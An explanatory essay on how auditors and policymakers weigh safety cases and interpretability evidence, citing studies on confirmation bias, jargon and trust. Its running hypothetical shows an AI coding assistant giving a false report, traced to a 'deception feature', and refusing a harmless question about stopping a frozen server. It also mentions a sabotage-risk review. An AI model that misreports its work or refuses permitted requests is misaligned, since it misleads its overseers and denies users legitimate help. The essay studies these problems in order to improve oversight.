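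Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. Writing a safety case encourages this bias because the task is to argue that the system is safe. A reviewer who receives only supporting evidence has little reason to consider that the system might be unsafe. A company that attributes a model's refusal to an overactive violence feature, for example, might report the passages that fit this explanation and never look for ones that don't.

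Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, is one of the best-known critics of safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) cites her among those who think safety cases may do harm, even apart from their cost. Habli and colleagues might be expected to defend the practice, because they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of its theory. They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible concern.

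They reply mainly that both sides need better evidence. They found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety, and most of it was literature reviews, interviews and accounts of single projects. Some critics think companies would do better to follow detailed technical standards, but nobody has properly compared the two approaches.

Habli and colleagues also think testing whether safety cases have any effect would be pointless, because they certainly have at least one, which is to cost money that a company could spend on other safety work. They want researchers to compare rival accounts, including unflattering ones, of how safety cases change what engineers do. In the worst case, they write, producing a safety case gives engineers the impression that safety cases are valuable. The same worry applies to interpretability, since a team that spends months tracing a circuit may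 become more confident in its model whether or not the circuit is right.

The Nimrod safety case is one example, and investigators examined it after the accident, when they knew which danger mattered. It shows that an endorsed safety case can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens.

### Six certified safety cases and more than twenty missed problems

Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, suspected that the format of a safety case contributes to confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reported an experiment on whether the notation people use to write a safety argument changes its structure. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) described the result only as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leads to confirmation bias, because it prompts writers to look for an argument that the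 system is safe. The experiment examined how people construct arguments, so it provides only indirect evidence about reviewers.

The 2019 paper also describes six safety cases that Hobbs's own company, BlackBerry QNX, prepared for its operating system between 2010 and 2016. The company produced two versions of each. It made one in GSN because external auditors expected that format. It made the other to convince its own safety engineers, using a Bayesian network, which calculates confidence in a conclusion from estimated probabilities for the evidence. The auditors were satisfied every time, and the product received its safety certificates.

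In 2018, the company had its engineers argue that the same product was unsafe, a technique covered in a later section. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix, and the company sent the certification body 13 formal requests for permission to fix them later.

One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automated check whenever they submit a code change. In earlier years, programmers had said they followed the rule, and a random sample of changes supported them. When the company asked whether they could think of any exceptions, some said that people did not always publish new results after revising a change. They had worried about this for some time but had not had a suitable occasion to mention it.

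Hobbs writes that auditors could have found all the problems he describes, but did not. His account is one company's description of its own product, with no comparison group, so a fresh review in the old style might have found some of the same problems. But for years both the numerical version and the diagrams had failed to reveal these problems, so changing the format evidently did not make up for asking the wrong question.

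An auditor could easily make the same mistake with an interpretability explanation. If the auditor asks whether the violence feature responds to threats, the company can supply hundreds of passages in which it does. No one would mention that the feature also responds to instructions for stopping a frozen program unless the auditor asked about exceptions.

### What formal logic can and cannot check

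Some computer scientists want to write safety arguments in formal logic, so that a program can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Graydon examined 20 papers that propose formalising safety arguments or similar ones. None provided substantial evidence that formalising helps, or even that the errors a program could catch are common.

One of the papers cited the 2006 fallacy study as evidence that safety arguments need formal checking. Graydon examined the kinds of fallacy in that study and found that none was strictly a matter of logical form. For example, a program can't tell whether training records show that a training design is valid, because that depends on what the words mean.

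He illustrates the problem with a fictional Desert Bank. The premises are that Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that anything true of banks in general is true of Desert Bank. A program will conclude that Desert Bank is next to a river because it treats "bank" as a single symbol. A person sees at once that the word has two meanings.

An argument about the coding assistant's "deception feature" could go wrong in the same way. If the company used the same symbol for both the feature's label and deception in the ordinary, intentional sense, a program would accept the conclusion that the assistant meant to mislead the user.

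Formal checking could catch the plainest kind of circularity, where the conclusion also appears among the premises. But it would miss the circularity of the "harm-avoidance circuit" explanation if the company used one symbol for the refusal and another for the circuit's activity.

John Rushby, one of the researchers whose proposals Graydon discusses, makes the best case for formal logic. He argues that if software checks the logic, expert reviewers can spend their limited time on the parts that need judgement. Graydon objects that reviewers can't judge the premises separately from the way the argument uses them. For instance, a measurement of a program's running time may be accurate but misleading if the argument applies it where other tasks interrupt the program.

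Many managers and safety assessors can't read formal notation, either. An auditor without the training might have to accept the company's word that a program had verified the argument. Graydon suggests measuring how well such readers understand formal arguments and how many logical errors reviewers miss without help from a program. He claims only that nobody has shown that formal logic makes reviewers better, not that it makes them worse. Rushby himself acknowledges that the benefit is still a hypothesis.

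Researchers also haven't tested whether formal logic makes a safety argument more convincing than it deserves. The closest evidence is the experiment in which many highly educated readers rated a research abstract higher when it included a meaningless equation.

### Confidence scores that hide the important hazard

Another proposal is to calculate how confident a reviewer should be in a safety case. The author or reviewer rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a score for the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such techniques and found that nine give implausible results in some cases. They had no suitable worked example on which to base a counterexample for the other three.

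Some of the counterexamples hide missing or contrary evidence, and others depend on how broadly the analyst defines each hazard. A simple average can have both faults. Suppose a system has ten hazards, and the reviewer is 95% confident that the company has controlled nine of them but only 5% confident about the tenth. The average is 86%, which sounds reassuring even though the tenth hazard could cause an accident by itself. If the company then lists each of the other nine hazards as two, the average rises to 90% without any change to the system.

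Researchers who propose these techniques usually support them with an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to test the techniques empirically. In one, 31 master's students judged steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step. The technique's predictions differed from the students' ratings by about as much (0.7 to 1.1 points).

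Graydon and Holloway call this result encouraging, but point out that the researchers used the same data to set up the technique and to test it. The students may also have misjudged the arguments, in which case a technique that agreed with them would be wrong too.

In the other attempt, researchers presented a technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and the rest were neutral. Their answers measure how credible the technique seemed, since they had no data on how well it worked.

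Graydon and Holloway warn that the "seductive appearance of computational rigor" may lead decision-makers to trust a result that is only superficially plausible, but they didn't test whether this happens. Hobbs, who co-authored one of the 12 techniques, describes a related problem, false precision. A calculation can turn rough guesses such as "about 60%" and "about 75%" into a confidence of 78.73662772635%. He still sees a use for numbers, because they let an engineer test how much a conclusion depends on one piece of evidence. A reviewer can use a score this way without treating it as a measure of safety.

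### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments and have them reviewed. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models might carry out sabotage, together with a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. These conclusions are compatible, because a true claim can have a weak argument behind it, but a policymaker who reads only the verdict will miss the doubts. Like the 2006 study, a single review can't show how many flaws the reviewers missed.

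In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce safety cases for frontier training. If governments adopt the proposal, more reviewers will have to judge safety cases, some of which may rely on interpretability evidence.

Several of the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues list would be easy to commit with interpretability evidence. One is "oversimplification", which means citing evidence from a model of a system without showing that the model matches the system. A circuit diagram is a simplified model of a language model, so a company that relies on a diagram has to show that it is faithful to the language model.

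Another flaw is "arguing from ignorance", or treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. Claiming that a model has no tendency to deceive because a search of its features found none can be an example. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception for a search thorough enough that it would probably have found the evidence if it existed. Graydon gives the example of someone who opens her garage, sees no car, and rightly concludes that there isn't one.

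Reviewers can find this exception hard to apply. In the radioactive-waste case, Reviewer A marked one passage as an argument from ignorance, but the two reviewers later agreed that its reasoning was sound. With a language model, whether the exception applies depends on technical facts about the search. Current methods may miss many features, so finding no deception feature is much weaker evidence of absence than seeing an empty garage. Greenwell and colleagues could choose safety cases that non-specialists were able to follow, but an auditor has to review whatever argument the developer submits.

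## How do policymakers and regulators weigh technical explanations?

Policymakers usually see less of a developer's argument than auditors do, sometimes only one sentence. None of the experiments described so far showed legislators or regulators findings about a model's internals, so they can't establish which formats these readers find credible. Related evidence comes from police officers and citizens who received an algorithm's advice, from a claim about interpretability that an investment firm made to American and British policymakers, and from what banking supervisors use explanations for.

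### Police officers and an algorithm that agreed with them

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested whether explanations make public officials trust an AI system's advice, using 124 Dutch police officers as participants. Police officers are an imperfect stand-in for legislators because they apply rules to single cases and don't write them, but they do have professional judgement to weigh against a technical recommendation.

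Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places from which to help seal off the area. A mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place they would expect to be right. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to escape on the highway in a fast car.

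The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place or the other one, and whether the recommendation included a reason. The reason for the place near the highway was that robbers often flee that way, and the reason for the other place was that this would keep suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

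| Recommendation | Trust without a reason | Trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the matching recommendations about 0.38 points more than the others. Giving reasons raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The officers had noticed the reasons, since they rated recommendations with reasons as more detailed.

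The results do not rule out that explanations make a difference to officials. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of giving a reason runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, and its upper end is slightly larger than the estimated effect of agreement. Selten and colleagues accept that a larger sample might reveal a small effect but doubt that it would matter much in practice.

Officers may also have learned little from the reasons, since the researchers had based them on what officers said in the interviews. Neither place was the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers distinguished good advice from bad.

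Selten and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring because it suggests that officers don't follow an algorithm blindly. But the same habit would lead officers to accept a faulty recommendation that matched their own view. Expertise may not prevent this. The researchers cite earlier work in which people who knew a subject well also favoured information that confirmed their views.

### Citizens trusted any explanation

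Members of the public responded differently in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), which reports two survey experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise citizens. The first experiment had 717 participants and tested an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the reasons for the recommendation, and the two combined. All three raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

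The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told a person specifically how to get the outcome they wanted. The researchers concluded that explaining a recommendation in any form strengthens trust. They suggest that citizens may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

If they are right, a developer could gain credibility with the public by publishing interpretability findings of any quality. The experiments don't show this, because each kind of explanation had some content. The copying-machine experiment did include an empty reason, which worked for the small request but less well for the large one.

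The contrast with the police officers may be partly statistical, since the citizen experiments had many more participants and could detect smaller effects. The tasks and explanations also differed. But the contrast fits the earlier experiments, in which explanations influenced readers more when they had no expectation of their own. Officers have a view about where robbers go, whereas citizens using a police service may have little to compare its advice with.

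Legislators probably resemble both the citizens and the police officers in these studies. Few have any expectations about a model's internals, like the citizens, but many already have a view on whether AI needs more regulation, like the officers. A technical claim that supports that view might therefore meet very little resistance. This is a guess based on the studies, none of which involved legislators.

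### The claim that the black-box problem was solved

Critics of AI often call models "black boxes", meaning that nobody can see the reasoning behind their output. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president and the UK Parliament that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* on the If Anyone Builds It website. The website accompanies a book that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, so it is not a neutral source.

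The firm made this argument to the US Senate. Casado (2023), a general partner at the firm, was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI when he wrote on December 6, in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

Andreessen Horowitz seems to have adapted one text for several audiences. Whole passages of its *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, match Casado's statement except that they refer to the United Kingdom instead of the United States. The inquiry covered possible trends in language models, the risks and opportunities of adopting AI, and the differences between open and closed models, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. An unsupported sentence in the shared text could therefore reach lawmakers in two countries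 with little extra work by the firm.

Casado names no method, model or paper that solved the problem, though earlier in the same statement he complains that people who predict human extinction from AI offer "minimal or no data". Unlike most of the explanations in the experiments on jargon, charts and citations, his claim gave readers nothing that looked like evidence. If it convinced any officials, the standing of the people behind it or its fit with the officials' existing views probably influenced them more than its format did.

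Casado's argument also depended on this claim. He writes that open-source software is safe because huge numbers of people search each line of code for flaws. That reasoning works for code that programmers wrote and others can read. But most of what a language model does depends on its weights, and a company can publish billions of them without anyone knowing what they do. More than a year later, Sharkey and colleagues reported that developers still almost never understood the mechanisms behind their models' abilities. Unless researchers had solved the black-box problem, the comparison with ordinary code was weak.

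Supporters of open models have a better argument, one that doesn't depend on the claim. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) quotes research by Casper and colleagues, who found that access to a model's weights and activations lets an auditor attack the model more strongly and interpret it more thoroughly. So publishing a model helps people investigate it, even though they can't yet explain most of what it does.

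### Who was to blame for it?

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objected that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Yet well-known people signed the letter to President Biden. *If Anyone Builds It* lists the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who then headed Meta's AI research. *Press Herald* adds the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify.

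If Anyone Builds It reports that Casado, when pressed, acknowledged that the claim was untrue. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. According to the website, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have corrected the record with either government. An official who counted the signatures as expert endorsement would have been wrong about at least one.

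Researchers then disagreed about whether their own field had contributed to the claim. In *EIS XIII*, Stephen Casper (scasper, 2024) argued that Anthropic had oversold its interpretability results and that this seemed to have led to the claim. Cody Rushing, a commenter, replied that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that much remained to be done, and that the error was the firm's. Nanda agreed with Rushing and accused the firm of lying to governments. Casado's later admission doesn't settle whether the firm lied, because it leaves open what he and his colleagues knew when they wrote the text.

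The timing suggests that the research did not justify Casado's claim. In October 2023, Anthropic had extracted features from a small, single-layer model. Its results on a large model came out in May 2024, months after his statement. Even those results covered only some of the features in one company's model, which is far from explaining why AI models in general behave as they do.

scasper accepted most of the criticism but still thought it worth asking how people in government come to believe that the problem is solved. One of his examples is Anthropic's statement that "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". A researcher would understand this to mean that the method finds some features that people can label. A policymaker might take it to mean that people can now interpret large models. The sentence is defensible on the first reading and false on the second,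 and nothing in its wording would warn a reader from outside the field.

The format of the Senate's AI forums might have exposed the error. According to the U.S. Senate's roadmap on AI policy, senators moderated nine forums in which experts challenged one another. Casado submitted his statement to one of them, and the Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists him alongside Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both could have disputed the claim. But that forum was about the risks of AI, and a separate one covered transparency and explainability. In a discussion of extinction and national security, a written sentence about interpretability might easily pass without comment.

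The episode shows what policymakers received, but no one has established whether the claim changed an official's mind or the text of a law.

### What banking supervisors need

Explanations already matter more directly in finance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites mortgage assessment as a use where the law can rule out a system because nobody can explain its decisions. Most models used in finance are much simpler than a chat assistant, so supervisors have had a better chance to work out what they want from an explanation.

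Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for one person's credit score, from global explanations, which describe how the model behaves on average over many people. They think global explanations are especially useful to banking supervisors, who look for unexpected patterns that might indicate discrimination.

Local explanations aren't enough for this. Suppose a lender's model rejects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one district and 150 of 1,000 from another, although incomes and debts are similar in both. Every rejection letter might give an accurate reason that sounds sensible, but a supervisor who read all 450 could still miss the difference between the districts, which is obvious from the totals. Participants had a similar problem with the unfair bar-exam model. They saw it one candidate at a time, and none of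 them fully worked out what it was doing.

Explanations also give a bank's modelling staff and its supervisor a basis for argument. Citing the European Central Bank, Bauer and colleagues write that the supervisor uses them to oversee the bank, challenge it and decide whether to intervene. By this standard, an explanation is useful if it gives the supervisor something to dispute, and a reader's satisfaction with it is a poor guide to whether it does. However, this account comes from academics, and supervisors might rank their needs differently.

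Laws often require explanations for the person affected by a decision, rather than for auditors or policymakers. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract because of a poor credit score. She later obtained a score that showed very good credit, but the scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, cited trade secrets and would not properly explain the first score. The court held that she was entitled to the relevant information about how the company had used her data, in an intelligible form, and that trade secrecy gave the company no absolute right to refuse.

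Bauer and colleagues interpret the judgment as referring to a local explanation that tells someone what would have to change for their score to be different. In the French loan experiment, "what if" statements like this helped people change the outcome but made them worse at predicting other decisions. A format that suits the applicant could therefore mislead a supervisor who generalises from a few examples.

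Global explanations only partly carry over to language models. A credit model has a fixed list of inputs and one kind of output, so a supervisor can tabulate its decisions by district or age. A chat assistant accepts any text, so someone has to decide which questions to count. Averages can also easily miss rare failures, which are often what regulators of language models worry about most.

### Laws that leave the kind of explanation open

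In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) ask why policymakers haven't demanded more genuine explainability. They think one cause is that official documents use words such as "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely, and seldom specify which kind of explanation they require.

Above all, Witzel and colleagues want policy to distinguish between ante hoc and post hoc explanations. An ante hoc explanation comes from a model simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a points system. A post hoc explanation is an account, produced afterwards, of a model that people can't follow. It often comes from a second, simpler model built to imitate the first.

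Post hoc explanations hid the bail model's use of race from law students, most of whom accepted the explanations. A regulator who required only "an explanation" might have accepted them too.

Witzel and colleagues have a commercial interest because their company has developed its own explainability method. They also leave generative AI out of their analysis. Nobody can build a large language model that people can follow directly, so a rule favouring ante hoc explanations would in practice bar such models from certain uses. Such a rule may be reasonable for credit decisions, but it doesn't help a regulator judge an interpretability explanation of a chat assistant.

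Even the more detailed European rules focus on how an explanation reads. Bauer and colleagues quote the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires a "clear and comprehensible" explanation, and the AI Act, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful" ones. These phrases describe the reader's experience, so a plausible explanation can satisfy them without being faithful, though a court might well treat an inaccurate explanation as a breach of either law. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology lists accuracy as a principle separate from meaningfulness, but its guidance isn't binding.

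### Reading at second or third hand

Regulators and legislators differ in how well they can check a technical explanation. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, and a banking supervisor can question the people who built one. A legislator normally has neither power, and depends on staff, witnesses, companies and campaigners to explain what the technical evidence means. Under the Illinois law, the auditor will receive the developer's unredacted material, while a legislator writing such a law may have only a few hours of testimony to rely on.

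A legislator's mistake can also affect more systems and last longer than an auditor's. An auditor who wrongly accepts an explanation has misjudged one developer, and someone may notice the error at the next annual audit. A legislator who wrongly believes that researchers can read models' reasoning might exempt a whole class of systems from testing, and amending the law could take years.

Legislators have the advantage of often hearing from witnesses who disagree with each other, which can let them compare explanations. In the brain-scan research, readers who could compare a good explanation with a bad one usually chose the good one, provided that both looked equally scientific. But if legislators behave like the Dutch police officers, they may believe whichever witness agrees with them, and more witnesses make it easier to find one who does.

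Every intermediary can also drop a qualification. In the invented case of the coding assistant, suppressing the feature had only a modest effect, but the company told its auditor, "We traced the false report to a deception feature." A trade association might then tell a committee that developers can trace deception inside their models, and a committee member might say in a debate that developers can now detect when an AI is lying.

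The auditor could still ask for the figures behind the first summary. By the time of the debate, the sentence no longer refers to a particular model, feature or experiment, so a listener who doubted it would have trouble knowing which figures to ask for.

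## What helps reviewers judge explanations better?

An auditor who still has the developer's original explanation can question it, and this remedy has the best experimental support of those researchers have proposed. Researchers have also run a controlled test of rules for developers, with discouraging results. There is less evidence on the other three remedies: measuring whether an explanation improves decisions, keeping a record of doubts, and giving reviewers access to the model.

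A useful remedy has to help reviewers tell good explanations from bad ones. One that only made them more suspicious would lower their ratings of both. Side-by-side comparison and classroom exercises like the one in Göttingen might help reviewers tell the difference, but none of the evidence on them comes from auditors.

### Asking a question the explanation should answer

Cruz and Lombrozo tested two ways of drawing readers' attention to the gaps that jargon seems to fill. In the first experiment, 1,026 people rated explanations of phenomena such as the link between scented candles and bladder cancer. Half read circular explanations, half read complete ones, and everyone read one version with jargon and one without.

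After rating an explanation, participants spent at least 30 seconds answering a question such as "How do dangerous chemicals induce changes in cell replication?" Only the complete explanations, not the circular ones, contained the answer. Participants then rated the same explanation again. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's statistical estimates.

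| Explanation | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, plain | 2.86 | 3.05 |
| Circular, with jargon | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Complete, plain | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Complete, with jargon | 4.50 | 4.29 |

The question reduced the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations from 0.96 points to 0.54. As Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted, most of the drop in satisfaction with the jargon version was associated with an increase in perceived gaps.

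The question less clearly helped people tell good explanations from bad ones. The gap between ratings of complete and circular explanations barely changed when both contained jargon (0.68 before, 0.70 after), and it shrank from 1.43 to 1.19 when both were plain. It grew most, from 0.47 to 0.65, when a plain complete explanation was compared with a circular one full of jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo did not test these comparisons, and different people rated the two kinds of explanation, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

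After the question, people also reported more gaps in complete explanations with jargon, and the increase was about as large as for circular explanations with jargon. This may be because the researchers put the jargon into the question too, which probably made it harder to answer. A follow-up question therefore seems to reduce the undeserved credit people give jargon, but it can also make a sound technical explanation look incomplete.

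### Writing the explanation yourself

In the second experiment, 512 people each read and rated four circular explanations, two plain and two with jargon. They then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon and rated the originals again. Satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose by 0.13, so writing had not simply made people harsher. It halved the advantage of jargon, from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

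Every explanation in this experiment was circular, so the experiment can't show whether writing helps people recognise a good one. Some participants may also have forgotten which explanations contained jargon by the time they rated them again, and the experiment had no group that waited without writing to check for this.

Cruz and Lombrozo then asked 421 new people to rate the explanations that participants had written. Writers in every group had underestimated how good their own explanations would seem to others, although Cruz and Lombrozo had expected those who read jargon to overestimate it.

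In an unplanned analysis, the researchers looked at whether writers who expected higher ratings received them. Among people who had read jargon but left it out of their own version, the correlation between expected and actual ratings was 0.06 before writing, which could be chance, and 0.16 afterwards, which is still weak. Writing may have given them a slightly better idea of how well they could explain the subject.

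Only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon kept any of it, but the new readers rated those 0.92 points higher than explanations written after reading plain text. Explanations that dropped the jargon were rated 0.14 points higher, a difference that could be chance. Writers weren't assigned to keep the jargon, so those who kept it may have been better writers. Still, an auditor who copies the phrase "harm-avoidance circuit" into a memo may make the memo more convincing to the lead auditor without adding any evidence.

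### Both exercises on one claim

Suppose the company says its assistant refused to answer the question about the frozen server because the assistant's harm-avoidance circuit was active. The auditor needs to ask a question that only a complete explanation could answer, such as "What in the user's message activated the circuit, and how did that lead to a refusal?" Asking whether the circuit is reliable would be less useful, because the company could just say yes.

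The auditor then puts the report away and writes two sentences on why the assistant refused, without using the company's labels. If the company named the circuit after its activity during refusals, the auditor can write only that a part of the model active during refusals was active during this one, which is plainly circular. If the company had done more work, the auditor might be able to write that the word "kill" activated a component that usually responds to threats, and that the refusals stopped when researchers switched it off.

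Cruz and Lombrozo did not test the ban on labels, and their participants could write whatever they liked. The participants were members of the public reading about unfamiliar science. Nobody has tried either exercise with auditors, but both take only a few minutes.

### Rules for the people who write explanations

Regulators could instead require developers to write better explanations. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week attempt to draft such a rule. Each week a sociology student wrote a policy and a computer science student tried to comply with it. To expose loopholes, the computer science student often also tried to produce an obviously bad explanation that still met the policy.

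The early drafts were vague. One called for developers to indicate the "confidence" of each output, and the technical team could not tell which of several numbers this meant. By the seventh week, the draft named the audiences for each explanation and required concrete examples of good use and misuse, as well as plain language at an eighth-grade reading level (roughly age 13 or 14). It still did not require evidence that the explanations worked. The team concluded that studies with human participants were an important form of such evidence, but the exercise did not include any.

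The following year, in experiments reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) gave a policy with many of the same requirements to a much larger group, 194 graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning. Most already had some experience as data scientists. Each had about eight hours of work to do, designing explanations for a device that checks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They had to explain both the device in general and one patient's result.

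In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of the policy, which differed in length and stated purpose. The wording made little difference, and students often ignored parts of the policy. In the second, 70 students received the detailed version and were told that their grade depended on compliance. They met more of the requirements, but only 20% disclosed which personal data the device used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

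The researchers also judged whether the intended readers, nurses and patients, could use the explanations.

| Problem | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Readers would need expertise in machine learning | 88% |
| The explanation ignored how people would use the device | 66% |
| Patients would need medical knowledge | 22% of those written for patients |
| Even experts could not interpret it, or it was technically wrong | 7% of those about one result, 12% of general ones |

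Grading for compliance reliably reduced only the second of these problems. Of the explanations of a single result, 87.7% required machine-learning expertise when students weren't graded for compliance, and 85.7% did when they were. Almost all of these explanations marked the parts of the eye photograph that had influenced the model, often with no instructions for reading the marks. One student printed the SHAP scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

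Students in the first experiment often claimed to have complied when they plainly had not. An auditor therefore has reason to check a developer's claim that its explanations are clear, ideally by testing them on their intended readers. Nahar and colleagues interviewed doctors and patients beforehand but did not test the explanations on any nurses or patients. The students also lacked the medical colleagues and compliance staff that a company might have, and a poor grade is a mild penalty compared with a fine.

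The study also concerned whether readers could use an explanation, which is different from whether the explanation is faithful. The researchers praised one explanation that gave the patient the diagnosis, what it meant, and advice to see an eye specialist urgently. This is probably what a patient needs, but an auditor could not use it to assess the model because it leaves out why the model reached the diagnosis. Rules based on what works for patients might therefore be of little use to auditors.

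Auditors could more easily borrow the deliberately bad explanations from the 2024 exercise to test their checklists. Suppose a checklist requires the company to name, in plain language, the internal component responsible for a behaviour. The sentence about the harm-avoidance circuit would meet that requirement, so the checklist also needs to require the company to explain how the component got its name.

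### Measuring whether an explanation improves decisions

If regulators did require evidence that explanations work, developers would need a way to measure it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring how much an explanation improves a specified decision. The researcher first lists the possible actions and the possible facts, then gives each combination a score. The researcher also needs data on how often each explanation goes with each fact. The value of the explanation is then:

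value = expected score of the best decisions made with it − expected score of the best decision made without it

In symbols, let *u(a, s)* be the score for action *a* when the truth is *s*, and let *z* be the explanation:

value = E_z[ max_a E(*u(a, s)* | *z*) ] − max_a E(*u(a, s)*)

The reader can choose a different action for each explanation in the first term, but must take the same action every time in the second.

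In an invented example, an auditor reviews 100 cases in which developers claim to have fixed a fault. Of these claims, 70 are sound and 30 are not. The auditor scores one point for approving a sound claim or rejecting an unsound one. Without explanations, the auditor does best by approving every claim, which scores 70 points.

Now suppose each claim comes with the result of a test on new cases, and 63 of the sound fixes pass but only 6 of the unsound ones. An auditor who approves only the fixes that pass will correctly approve 63 and correctly reject 24, for a score of 87. The test result raises the score by 17 points per 100 claims, or 0.17 per claim.

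Suppose instead that a confident technical account accompanies 66 of the sound claims and 27 of the unsound ones. Four of the seven claims without an account are still sound, so the best policy is again to approve everything. The account doesn't improve this decision, even though sound claims are slightly more likely to have one. This result depends on the scores, and it might differ for an auditor who considered a wrongly approved claim much worse than a wrongly rejected one.

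These figures describe an ideal reader who knows all the frequencies. Guo and colleagues separately measure the effect on real people by comparing their scores with and without the explanation, and this effect can be negative. A format that only made auditors more suspicious would raise their scores on unsound claims but lower them on sound ones, so the total score shows whether the format helped overall.

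Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reader who already has the model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it contains no new information. On this view, explanations help people only because people can't extract everything from the data themselves. The result doesn't directly apply to an auditor who lacks the model, because a reading of the model's internals may contain information that the input and output don't.

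The researchers applied their measure to two earlier studies, including one from 2019 in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so which words were highlighted may have made little difference. Any highlighting may have made people follow the model more often, which would help if the model was usually right. Better decisions therefore do not prove that readers can judge an explanation.

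In the other study, from 2021, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Explanations raised or lowered their accuracy by at most about two points. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this, because the explanations contained almost no helpful information that people were not already using. They made this argument after the results were known, but researchers can do the check in advance by collecting people's decisions without explanations, then calculating how much an explanation could add.

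Their interpretability case is closer to an audit. They trained one small model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and the reader had to tell which model had produced a piece of text. The explanations listed one to five labelled features from a sparse autoencoder. Three features gave an ideal reader nearly all the available information, but the actual reader gained nothing from one or two features, two percentage points from three, and four points from five.

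However, the reader was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. The result suggests that a report can contain the necessary information and its reader can still be unable to use much of it, but it doesn't measure how large that problem is for people. The researchers also knew the right answer because they had trained both models. An auditor seldom has a set of cases with known answers and usually has to decide about a single claim.

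### Writing down the reasons to doubt

Safety engineers can list the ways a single claim might be wrong and deal with each one. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in an argument might fail. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record defeaters in a safety case drawn as a diagram.

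A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the diagram, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The software then marks that part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. Someone has to investigate the doubt before the case can count as complete. If the doubt is justified, the company must change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the problem as a minor remaining risk. If not, the doubt stays in the diagram as a note, together with the answer.

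For example, the company claims to have corrected the assistant's "violence toward people" feature. An auditor records a concern that the correction may work only for the word "kill", because every test question contained that word. The company can challenge this evidence with its own defeater, a later test that used "abort" and "terminate". If the auditor accepts the later test, the concern no longer counts against the claim, but next year's auditor can still see what the company tested and why.

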